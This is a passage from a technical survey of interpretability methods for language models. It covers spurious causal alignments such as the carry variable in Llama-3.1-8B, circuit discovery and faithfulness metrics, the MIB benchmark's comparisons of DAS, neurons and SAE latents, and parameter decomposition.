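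In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had to classify the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The model should rely on the adjectives, but a learned alignment linked the topic to the answer, so that changing the subject from entertainment to food, or back, pushed the answer towards "positive" or "negative". On nouns and adjectives absent from training, these swaps raised the probability of the intended answer relative to the other by a factor of 37 on average. The alignment wasn't perfect, because swaps between two subjects of the same kind also shifted the sentiment.

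Nobody would seriously propose these rules. Watching the model without intervening is enough to reject the rule about gender, because the model writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". A parasite is much harder to notice when it resembles an algorithm that the network might plausibly use.

### The carry digit

Children learn to add two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, carrying 1 if the result is above 9, and then adding the tens digits. A public benchmark for interpretability methods proposes this algorithm for language models. If a model uses this algorithm, copying the carry variable from 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 = 91, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

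Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions with 99.1% accuracy, but earlier work that used rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues succeeded, most clearly at layer 20. Three further experiments suggest that this success was not a discovery of the carry variable, though a researcher could easily have reported it as one.

The researchers ablated the plane that contains the map's two re-mixed coordinates. If the model used this plane to carry when adding, its accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing randomly chosen planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The researchers could control the answer through the plane even though the model could add almost perfectly without it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because self-repair may have made up for the loss, and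 the small drop may mean that the plane plays a minor role.

They also trained new maps with the wrong target. When a swap changed the carry, it now had to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. All nine versions reached at least 96.6% accuracy, which self-repair can't explain. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when a carry appears. If the same procedure can link the carry to any of these changes, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model makes that link itself.

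Finally, they mapped the plane by moving activations from randomly chosen prompts to points all over it and recording how the answer changed. In the carry plane, sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other diagonal. Both groups lay in a region where the answer didn't change, so giving a sum both coordinates of one from the opposite group has no effect. The swap worked only because it replaced one coordinate and left the other, which sent the activation outside both groups. Likewise, in the example with g and n, replacing both coordinates gives (1, −0.5) and leaves the verb singular.

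As a control, Sutter and colleagues mapped a plane for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Singular subjects lay in the region where the model writes singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region where it writes plural verbs. The direction that separated the subjects was no longer at right angles to the one that steered the verb. The positions of the groups are better evidence than the angle between the directions, because a linear map can change angles but cannot move a point out of the region that contains it. One faithful control can't show how often the diagnostic would be wrong.

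None of this shows that Llama lacks a carry variable. As Sutter and colleagues note, the model could store one nonlinearly.

### Ruling out spurious alignments

Defenders of causal abstraction can accept most of these results by limiting what they claim an alignment shows. Wu and colleagues say that an algorithm with an IIA of 100% faithfully explains the network's behaviour "under the set of interventions we perform". Parasites also meet this standard, so the strength of the explanation depends on which interventions researchers perform. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, swapping both coordinates can distinguish a real carry variable from a parasite when single-coordinate swaps cannot.

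*Parasite Features* cites Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* as one of several works that call for more attention to robustness and generalisation, so the practical dispute is mostly about which additional checks an alignment needs.

Researchers can keep the map simple, which removes the lookup tables and makes parasites harder to construct, but dormant pathways and some parasites remain possible even when the map is a rotation. A map that is too simple can also miss a real variable. Sutter and colleagues recommended in 2025 that researchers use only linear maps if they have reason to expect the network to store the variable linearly, and otherwise weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Reporting results for several types of map would at least show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of map.

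Random networks provide a useful baseline for flexible maps. If a map scores 100% on a random Pythia model, its score on the trained model can't show what training produced. This control is probably weaker against parasites, because they need a direction that steers the output in the intended way, and a random network may not have one. The attempts to link the carry to changes of 1 to 9 are a better control for parasites, because they test a false algorithm on the trained network. They work much like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes.

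New inputs help if they differ from the old ones in the right way. In the Pythia experiment, new names exposed the flexible map, but new nouns and adjectives didn't expose the parasite that linked topic to sentiment. More singular subjects would do little to test the rule about gender and verbs, but "the men next to the counter" would refute it, because the model would write "are" after a masculine subject.

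Another check is whether the network could produce the swapped activations on its own. The copying network never produces (3, 2, 1), and no sentence gives g = 0. Sutter and colleagues describe related work by Grant and colleagues (2025), who distinguish harmless departures from the normal range, in directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious ones that activate unusual pathways. A parasite can still move an activation to a value that the network produces for other inputs. Banning all unfamiliar activations would also exclude some of the most informative experiments, such as pasting a blue egg's shape into a red cube when the pictures show only blue eggs and red cubes.

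Swapping a larger group of coordinates takes little compute and would have raised doubts about the feed-forward direction in GPT-2, the rule about gender and the carry plane. In all three cases, the effect disappeared when the swap included the surrounding coordinates. But a larger swap can hide a real variable if the group contains two copies whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain their result, though they think it unlikely that so many layers would contain such pairs.

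A necessity test measures whether the network still performs the task without the candidate. The carry plane did badly on this test, but the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model did well, since addition mostly failed without them. Comparing an ablation with random ones of the same size, as Sutter and colleagues did, guards against mistaking general damage for the loss of a variable. A small drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the variable or compensate for its loss. Finding out which requires tracing how the rest of the network responds.

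## Circuits and the choice of their parts

Researchers look for circuits to trace how the rest of a network responds to a change. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections proposed as the cause of a behaviour. It forms a graph whose nodes are the parts, with an edge between two parts if one affects the other. The graph describes where a candidate variable's value comes from and what it changes, which the variable alone does not. But researchers must choose the nodes before they can search for a circuit, so a circuit does not settle what to count as a variable.

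### Finding a circuit

Most circuit searches follow the same steps. A common test case is the name task that Makelov and colleagues used, in which a model must, for example, complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

1. Choose the nodes and edges. The nodes might be layers, attention heads, neurons or latents. In a transformer, an edge can join any part to any later one, because they all share the residual stream.
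2. Choose contrasting inputs. Each sentence gets a partner with a different right answer, such as one in which Mary gives the apple to John.
3. Score the edges or nodes. The exact method patches in each one's value from the partner sentence and measures the change in the output, which takes a separate run every time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation between the two sentences by the rate at which the output changes with that activation (the gradient).
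4. Prune. Keep the highest-scoring edges or nodes, up to a chosen size.
5. Test. Ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

The usual measure in the last step is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the network's output score for the right answer minus its score for the partner's answer. N is the whole network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 has the same m as the whole network.

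Suppose the input to the egg-and-cube layer is a red cube, (1, 1), and its partner is a blue cube, (−1, 1). The preference for "red cube" over "blue cube" is 2h₁, which is 2 for the whole network and −2 when both neurons take the blue cube's values. A circuit containing only h₁ keeps h₁ at 1 and takes h₂ from the blue cube, so its preference is 2 and its faithfulness is (2 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 1.

If we use the mixed coordinates u and v as nodes instead, a circuit containing only u has a preference of 0 and a faithfulness of 0.5, so we need both nodes. This might suggest that the right nodes are the ones that give the smallest circuits. But the result reverses if the partner is a blue egg:

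| Partner of the red cube | Faithfulness of h₁ alone | Faithfulness of u alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue egg | 0.5 | 1 |

The coordinate u did not play the right role when tested, but it gives the smaller circuit whenever colour and shape change together. A small circuit is therefore weak evidence that its nodes are the network's variables.

### Scores for many sizes

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on where the researcher stops pruning. The *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) avoids this choice by testing each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges. Two scores summarize the plot of faithfulness against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a flat line at 1, and 0 is best.

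The two scores differ because faithfulness can exceed 1. Suppose the whole network's preference is 2 and the fully ablated network's is −2. If a circuit leaves out a part that normally works against the right answer, its preference might rise to 3, which gives a faithfulness of 1.25. A method whose circuits scored 1.25 at almost every size would have a CPR of about 1.25 and a CMD of about 0.25, while a perfect copy of the network would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. CPR therefore suits researchers who want to find the parts that help with a task, and CMD suits those who want to explain what the network does.

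On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, random circuits had a CMD of 0.74, while the best gradient-based methods reached 0.01. Exact patching did well on GPT-2 Small (0.02) but poorly on a small Qwen model (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly there partly because it ran on fewer examples, and partly because it tests each edge separately and so can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing many at once. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the edges worse than random scores did (0.28 compared with 0.44, where 1 is perfect).

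*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team filtered out edges that seemed to help on one sample of a task and hurt on another. Together with other changes to how the team chose edges, this gave some of the lowest CMDs. The highest CPR in the report is 3.20, for a standard gradient-based method on the name task in Gemma-2 2B. Circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.20 prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does, so they describe the model poorly.

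Both scores also give too little weight to the only circuits a person could hope to read, those with less than 10% of the edges. The scores measure area over the share of edges, and these circuits cover only a tenth of that range.

### Ablations and inputs

"Ablate everything outside the circuit" can mean many different experiments. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define one:

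- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or longer paths
- whether to replace values with zero, an average, noise or values from another input
- whether to do so at every position in the text or only some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

Published circuits differ on most of these, so their faithfulness scores are hard to compare. The choice of values also affects which circuit a search finds. In GPT-2 Small, Mueller and colleagues got a CMD of 0.03 when the search used values from partner sentences and 0.29 when it used averages. They expected a gap because the final test also used values from partner sentences.

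The partner sentences largely define the task. If the partner replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to account for the model's preference for "Mary" over a random name, not over "John". A part that takes the same value on both inputs scores zero, however much the network relies on it. In the egg-and-cube layer, h₂ is 1 for both the red cube and the blue cube, so the circuit leaves it out. If we then set h₂ to its average of 0, the output becomes a tie between "red cube" and "red egg", but faithfulness stays at 1 because m compares only "red cube" with "blue cube".

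### Attention heads and self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made the name task a standard test by describing a circuit for it in GPT-2 Small. The circuit's nodes are 26 attention heads. Wang and colleagues sorted these into seven classes and called the heads that copy the right name "name movers". Besides faithfulness, they tested completeness (whether the circuit includes everything the network uses for the task) and minimality (whether it includes anything unnecessary). The results supported the circuit but also showed gaps in it.

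Attention heads make convenient nodes because GPT-2 Small has only 144 of them and each head's attention shows which words it reads from. But a head outputs a whole vector, and Mueller and colleagues conclude in their survey that heads almost always have several functions. The label "name mover" describes what a head does in these sentences, and the graph doesn't show what the head's vector contains or what the head does in other text.

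This circuit also provided the first known example of self-repair, where later parts compensate for an ablated one. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated the three name movers and found that two later "negative" heads account for 39% of the repair. These heads normally lower the score of a name that earlier parts have promoted, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are gone. Other heads act as backups through a different mechanism.

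Self-repair makes a part look less important than it is. Suppose a head adds 3 to the preference for the right name, and a negative head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the first head removes both effects, so the preference falls by only 2.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, so removing them still caused a small, noticeable change.

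It is unclear whether a backup head belongs in the circuit. It may contribute little in a normal run, so a graph of that run can leave it out. But a graph without the head will wrongly predict what happens when the name movers fail. The negative heads raise a similar problem. Leaving them out can raise a circuit's CPR because they make the right answer less likely, but a description of what GPT-2 does should include them.

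### Latents and replacement models

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE latents instead of heads and neurons, because latents are usually easier to label. In one application, a person read the labels of the latents that a classifier relied on and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to its task, which made the classifier generalise better. The method also produced thousands of circuits without supervision.

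A graph built from SAE latents needs an extra node for the error, x − x̂, because the SAE's reconstruction x̂ never quite equals the activation vector x. Researchers who drop this node are studying an altered network, but if they keep it, some of the computation passes through a node that has no label. Faults in the dictionary also carry over to the graph. Because of absorption, for example, a graph of how Gemma-2-2B names the first letter of "short" could lack the "starts with S" latent.

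Researchers at Anthropic took this further in 2025 with attribution graphs. They trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and later ones. They then replaced the feed-forward layers with these latents to make a replacement model. For each prompt, they added error terms so that the replacement model gave the same output as the original, and they held the attention patterns fixed. This makes the effect of one latent on another linear, so the graph can show it as a single number. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had latents for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin.

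Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A replacement model has much wider layers than the original and often different nonlinearities, so it can perform computations that the original can't. It could therefore match the original's outputs through different internal steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. The recorded strengths can also be misleading. If an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, a small change upstream makes almost no difference and the gradient is close to zero, but removing the upstream node completely might still matter a lot. This second criticism applies equally to their own graphs.

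### Neurons again

Researchers turned to latents because they believed circuits made of neurons would be too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Those comparisons used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, after its last matrix has mixed the activations. The paper instead uses the activations just before that matrix, where the nonlinearity gives the layer a privileged basis. In Llama-3.1-8B, this made circuits about 100 times smaller.

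Latents still did slightly better until Arora and colleagues also changed how they scored the nodes. The earlier method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. Their method, RelP, holds parts of each nonlinear operation fixed at their values for the current input and calculates the gradient once. They used RelP only to choose the nodes, and tested each circuit on the original model by setting every node outside it to its average value.

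The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". A circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits made of latents needed about as many nodes. Tests on two Gemma-2 models gave similar results.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment without transcoders. Their search found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups in Anthropic's graph. Rescaling the neurons in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron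 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

Neurons need no extra training and leave no error term, and the interventions are good evidence that some neurons have the proposed roles. But a small circuit can still be hard to read. Because the researchers picked the 23 neurons by their descriptions, the match with Anthropic's groups is little evidence about the other 234. One of the most important neurons for verb agreement is negative for plural subjects in English, but positive for what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". The connections are even harder to interpret, since a graph that also pruned edges needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

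### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights, whereas heads, latents and neurons divide up what the network computes on a particular input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of the method, which required too much computation for all but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation required and made the method less sensitive to its settings.

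The newer versions write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components plus a small remainder:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each component as reading a weighted sum of the incoming activations, with weights v_c, and writing by adding a multiple of the vector u_c to the output.

For each input, an auxiliary network gives every component an importance between 0 (it can be ablated by any amount) and 1 (it must stay). The aim is to have as few important components as possible without changing the network's output.

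A decomposition could meet this aim by cheating, with a separate component for every training input, built to produce the right output for that input and marked as unimportant for all others. Like the table of twenty pictures, it would fit every case without explaining anything. Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring the output to stay correct when any combination of unimportant components is removed, not only when all of them are. If some components built for other inputs are left in, they add their own contributions and spoil the output.

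There are far too many combinations to test, so their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), samples some at random and searches for others that do the most damage. Its objective has five terms:

- the change in output under random ablations
- the change in output under the most damaging ablations found
- the total importance of the components
- an extra penalty on components that are important for many inputs
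- the size of the remainder Δ

VPD can still select the wrong variables. In the egg-and-cube network, we can split the last layer's matrix into a component that reads colour, h₁, and one that reads shape, h₂, in which case every picture needs both components. We can also split the same matrix into components that read u and v. For a red cube, v is exactly 0, so the second component does nothing and no choice of ablation can make it matter. Every picture needs only one component in this version, so the penalty on total importance is lower, even though u mixes colour and shape. Bushnaq and colleagues report signs of a similar fault in practice. Some components seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the sum they read was positive or negative. The component that reads u also does two jobs, because u is positive for red cubes and negative for blue eggs.

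In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, VPD used about 10,000 components, of which about 205 were important at any one position in a text. Allowing VPD up to eight times as many components barely changed the number it used, whereas transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew. This stability is an advantage of VPD's components over latents.

Another advantage is that components can span several attention heads. Many heads in the second layer attend to the previous word, and much of this behaviour came from one pair of components that spanned the heads. Ablating one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words. A graph with heads as nodes would have split this mechanism into several parts.

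The method also shows how much a small circuit can leave out. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a circuit that predicts "her" after "The princess lost". They did this in the usual way, by ablating everything outside the circuit at once, and found one with six components. Four carry information from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb. This circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the whole model. But when they switched some of the other components back on in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit pruned to withstand such combinations had 150 components and kept the probability at 0.443.

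The six components are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out whatever normally stops the rest of the model from producing a different one. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much published work on circuits has the same problem, because few searches test such combinations.

Their own decomposition is only partly robust. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the model's output had changed moderately, with a KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities) of 0.83. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a thorough search can combine tiny, meaningless effects from many unused components until they change the answer. They don't yet know how much robustness to require.

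## Comparing the candidates on the same task

Most of the studies so far tested one kind of candidate on a task of their own. A direct comparison needs the same network, target variable and test for every candidate. The *MIB* benchmark provides this in its variable track, which is separate from its circuit track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists it among the field's benchmarks for causal claims.

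### The tasks and their variables

For each of five tasks, Mueller and colleagues wrote down an algorithm and chose variables in it for methods to find:

| Task | Example | Target variables |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about colours | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered options | Position of the right option; its letter |
| School science questions | The same format, but the model needs to know some science | Position of the right option; its letter |
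| Two-digit addition | 17 + 25 | Whether the ones digits produce a carry |
| Facts about cities | "Paris is on the continent of" | The city's country, continent and language |
| The name task | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Position and identity of the repeated name |

The test pairs have to separate variables that normally go together. Suppose the base question's options are lettered A to D and the fourth is right, while the source question's options are lettered P to S and the second is right. Copying the position from the source should make the network answer "B", the letter of the base's second option, while copying the letter should make it answer "Q". A swap that copies the final answer also gives "Q", so it fails the test for position.

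The city task comes from RAVEL, a test that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It measures whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing the others. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which uses RAVEL to evaluate SAEs, gives the example of changing Paris's country from France to Japan while its language stays French. In MIB, half of the base prompts are about the attribute that the swap copies, so the answer should change, and the other half are about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. A swap that does nothing therefore scores about 50%.

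### How the benchmark scores each candidate

On every task except the name task, the methods intervene on the residual stream at one layer and one position in the text. The program converts the base and source activation vectors into the method's own units, replaces some of the base's units with the source's, and converts the result back. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

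The methods differ in their units:

- Neurons need no conversion.
- Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them.
- SAE latents come from public dictionaries, GemmaScope and LlamaScope. The program adds the base's reconstruction error back after each swap.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a learned subspace, with 16 dimensions for the position of an answer or the carry, and an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for a fact about a city.

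The other methods use a learned mask to choose which units to swap. Like the DAS subspace, the mask is trained on the algorithm's answers, so even the methods that found their units without labels use labels to choose among them. Mueller and colleagues also swapped the whole vector as a baseline. They excluded all examples that the network itself got wrong.

### The results

These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. Each cell gives the average over layers, then the best layer in brackets:

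| Units | Position (colours) | Position (science) | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| SAE latents | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
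| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

The table leaves out the letter of the right option because that test is too easy at the last layer. Copying the whole vector there, at the end of the prompt, copies the answer itself, so it scored 100%.

DAS came first in every column, and SAE latents did worse than neurons in every column. The results for Gemma-2-2B were similar, except that at the best layer SAE latents beat neurons by one point on three variables. On the name task, where the score is a squared error and lower is better, DAS got 2.20 for the position of the repeated name and 2.08 for its identity, while neurons got 2.22 and 2.35. Mueller and colleagues did not test SAEs on this task.

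Neurons did surprisingly well, given that there is little reason to expect the axes of the residual stream to be meaningful. This doesn't show that single neurons are the variables, because the mask can select hundreds of them, and a large enough set of coordinates can cover most of a subspace that aligns with none of them. The same applies to SAE latents. *PLOT* (2026) repeated the colour questions on Gemma-2-2B with five random seeds. Principal components averaged 86% over the two variables and SAE latents 76%. In one run, the mask needed 109 latents for the position of the right option, so anyone reading their labels one by one would probably have missed the variable.

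No method found the carry convincingly. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores were at chance. In Llama, DAS at first seemed to find it in the middle layers, using pairs such as 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Removing the carry from the first sum should give 82, but 82 is also the answer to the second sum, so copying the tens digit of the second answer would pass this test. Mueller and colleagues think this happened, because the alignment failed completely on randomly chosen pairs. The more flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues later controlled the carry, apparently without finding a variable that Llama uses.

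### Whether the test is fair to SAEs

DAS has an advantage because it is trained on the quantity the benchmark measures, for the variable being tested, while SAEs are trained on general text before anyone has chosen a variable. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this and treat DAS as a target for unsupervised methods. The comparison between SAE latents and neurons is fairer, since neither was designed for the benchmark and both methods used the same kind of mask. SAEs still have a handicap, because whatever they fail to reconstruct keeps its value from the base input. If part of a variable lies in that reconstruction error, no choice of latents can change that part.

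A deeper objection is that researchers chose which variables to test for. Take the egg-and-cube layer and the SAE with one latent for each type of object. The base is a red cube and the source is a blue egg, so copying the colour should give "blue cube". The latent for blue cubes is off for both pictures, so no mask can switch it on. Swapping only one of the two active latents gives (0, 0), which is a tie, and swapping both gives "blue egg". The SAE fails even though it reconstructs every activation vector exactly. If the network computed with types of object, this failure would show a flaw in the test.

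Whether a low score counts against SAEs depends on whether another method passes the same test. Swapping h₁ does give "blue cube", so the network has a colour variable that the SAE's latents don't separate. In the benchmark, the comparison is DAS, which found a 16-dimensional subspace in Llama that controlled the position of the correct option in 91% of swaps at the best layer. The position was therefore probably a reasonable variable to look for, unless that alignment is spurious. Every method did badly on the carry, so a low score there is hardly evidence against SAEs.

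### A dictionary built from labels

SAEs do better in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), which uses the name task to compare them with a dictionary built from labels. Every sentence has three attributes: the name that completes it, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The dictionary's vector for an attribute value, such as "the repeated name is John", is the average activation vector over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences. Adding a sentence's three vectors to the overall average approximates its activation vector.

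To change John to Mary, the edit subtracts John's vector and adds Mary's. It succeeds if GPT-2 Small then predicts the same next word as it does with the activation from a real sentence about Mary. For the SAEs, Makelov and colleagues allowed each edit to remove one latent and add another. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Without this check, an SAE that was just a larger version of the object dictionary could succeed by replacing the entire activation. It would need about 100,000 latents, one for every combination of names and order.

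Ordinary SAEs did much worse than the labelled dictionary, but two newer designs, gated and TopK, came close to it. Freezing the dictionary vectors at their random starting values made the results much worse, so the SAEs had learned something useful for the task. Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found that partly random SAEs nearly matched trained ones on their benchmarks.

However, the successful SAEs were trained only on sentences from the name task, and the TopK version used three latents per activation, exactly the number of attributes. Ordinary SAEs trained on general text did worse than those trained on the task. The dictionaries in MIB also came from general training, so the two studies don't conflict. An SAE can separate the right variables if its data are narrow and its sparsity suits the task, but researchers will rarely know the right number of latents before they know the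 variables.

### Higher scores and truer variables

In the 2025 shared task, one team entered two extensions of DAS that add a nonlinear step. Arad and colleagues report large gains on the city task in Llama. The simpler extension adds only an S-shaped curve. It raised the average score across layers from 75 to 84% for continent, from 58 to 70% for country and from 63 to 72% for language. The other extension, which has an extra two-layer network, did about the same. On the colour questions the gains were at most four points, and on the carry the simpler extension scored 53% against 54% for plain DAS.

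Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may compute the variable itself instead of finding the network's own. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps have this problem. It may be milder here because the two-layer network operates only during training, so part of the gain could come from a better search. We would need further controls to distinguish these explanations, such as running the same methods on a network with random weights.

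A linear alignment can also score too high. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare learned directions with copying the whole activation vector. Copying involves no training, so it transfers only what the network has computed at that place. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for copying the whole vector, which seems strange because DAS replaces only part of it.

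Suppose the source's activation differs from the base's by (3, 4), and the output score equals the first neuron's activation. Copying the whole vector raises the score by 3. Copying only along the direction (2, 1) adds (4, 2) to the base's activation and raises the score by 4. The increase is larger because this leaves out the remaining (−1, 2), which would have lowered the score by 1. The direction (2, 1) isn't a purer variable, and it even includes the second neuron, which has no effect on the score.

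DAS usually trains to make the target answer as likely as possible, which rewards such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole vector, most of the excess disappeared. The problem also appears in accuracy, though less clearly. They found 16,489 places in the networks where a DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector, and at 8,800 of these the direction's accuracy was also significantly higher.

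This doesn't overturn the ranking in MIB. When the target is the position of an option or the country of a city, the right answer depends on keeping some of the base's information, so copying the whole vector should fail. A high score there requires some separation of the target from the other information in the vector. But when two trained methods are a few points apart, the difference may come from their training objectives.

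### Newer methods

Two methods from 2026 narrow the gap between supervised and unsupervised candidates. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of factor analysers, which divides the activation space into regions instead of assuming that one set of directions serves all of it. The model describes an activation by the centre of its region and its offset from that centre along a few local directions. It learns the centres and directions without labels, and a mask then picks the useful ones, as with SAEs.

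The eight comparisons cover three facts about cities and the position of the right option in the colour questions, in each of two models. The regions beat SAE latents in all eight and neurons in five. DAS beat the regions in six, but the regions did better on the continent in both models, with 85.7% against 84.2% in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison with SAEs somewhat favours the regions, because Shafran and colleagues learned the regions from the benchmark's own training examples, while the SAEs had learned from general text.

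They also tried using only the centres in Gemma. Scores for the facts about cities barely changed, but the score for the position of an option fell from 80% to 39%. So the best kind of candidate may depend on the variable. A city's continent seems to correspond to where in the space an activation lies, and the position of an option to small movements within a region.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) keeps the learned subspace but doesn't require the researcher to write a whole algorithm. The researcher lists the answers that a variable can produce, such as the four option letters, and gives a rule for how a swap should change them. The network's own probabilities then supply the training targets. With equal data and training, the method performed on par with DAS on MIB. It can also be used on cases the network gets wrong, which MIB discards. On science questions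 with the correct answers withheld, its subspace followed the model's own answers better than a subspace trained on the correct ones.

Someone still has to think of the variable. For the carry, they even have to work out the sum with and without it to list the possible answers.

### Networks with a known algorithm

All of these scores depend on an algorithm that the network may not use. This is also true of RAVEL, because we don't know whether Llama stores Paris's continent separately from its country, even though we know which continent Paris is on. To test a method against a known answer, researchers can compile a program into a network's weights or train a network to follow one.

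Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer of this second kind, with six layers of four attention heads each, to carry out a simplified version of the circuit for the name task. They followed a procedure from InterpBench, a collection of such networks that Gupta and colleagues published in 2024. Because they knew which connections belonged to the circuit, they could count how often a search ranked a real connection above a spurious one. They used this network only to test circuits, so the results don't help us rank neurons, latents and subspaces.

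Hand-written networks have simple, artificial tasks and may store variables differently from ordinary trained networks. On the hierarchical equality task, for example, a method limited to individual neurons would succeed on the hand-written network but fail on the trained one.

### Three accounts of modular addition

Small networks trained on arithmetic are a useful middle case because nobody plans their algorithm, but researchers can work it out in detail. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Small transformers trained on it turn each number into an angle and store the angle's cosine and sine. If the two angles are α and β, the network must compute the cosine and sine of α + β. A feed-forward layer with ReLU does this, and researchers have given three successive accounts of how.

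In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described the layer as multiplying sines and cosines, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. They checked every possible input and found that products of sines and cosines described the result well. But they did not explain how a ReLU layer, which can only add, scale and cut off at zero, could multiply.

One of the researchers later suggested that it used the identity

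xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximated each square with straight segments, which ReLU neurons can do. This would work, and it would make the two squares intermediate variables of the network.

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) found that the layer approximates an integral instead. In the simplest case, the layer receives the sum of the two points on the circle, (cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β). This sum equals A(cos m, sin m), where m is the halfway angle (α + β)/2 and A is 2 cos((α − β)/2). A neuron that reads along the angle φ computes ReLU(A cos(m − φ)). If its outgoing weight is cos 2φ, and the neurons' angles are spread evenly around the circle, then adding up their contributions approximates

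∫ ReLU(A cos(m − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = ⅔ |A| cos 2m

with the integral taken over the full circle. Since 2m = α + β, this is the cosine the network needs, multiplied by a positive factor. Each neuron supplies one thin strip of the area under a curve.

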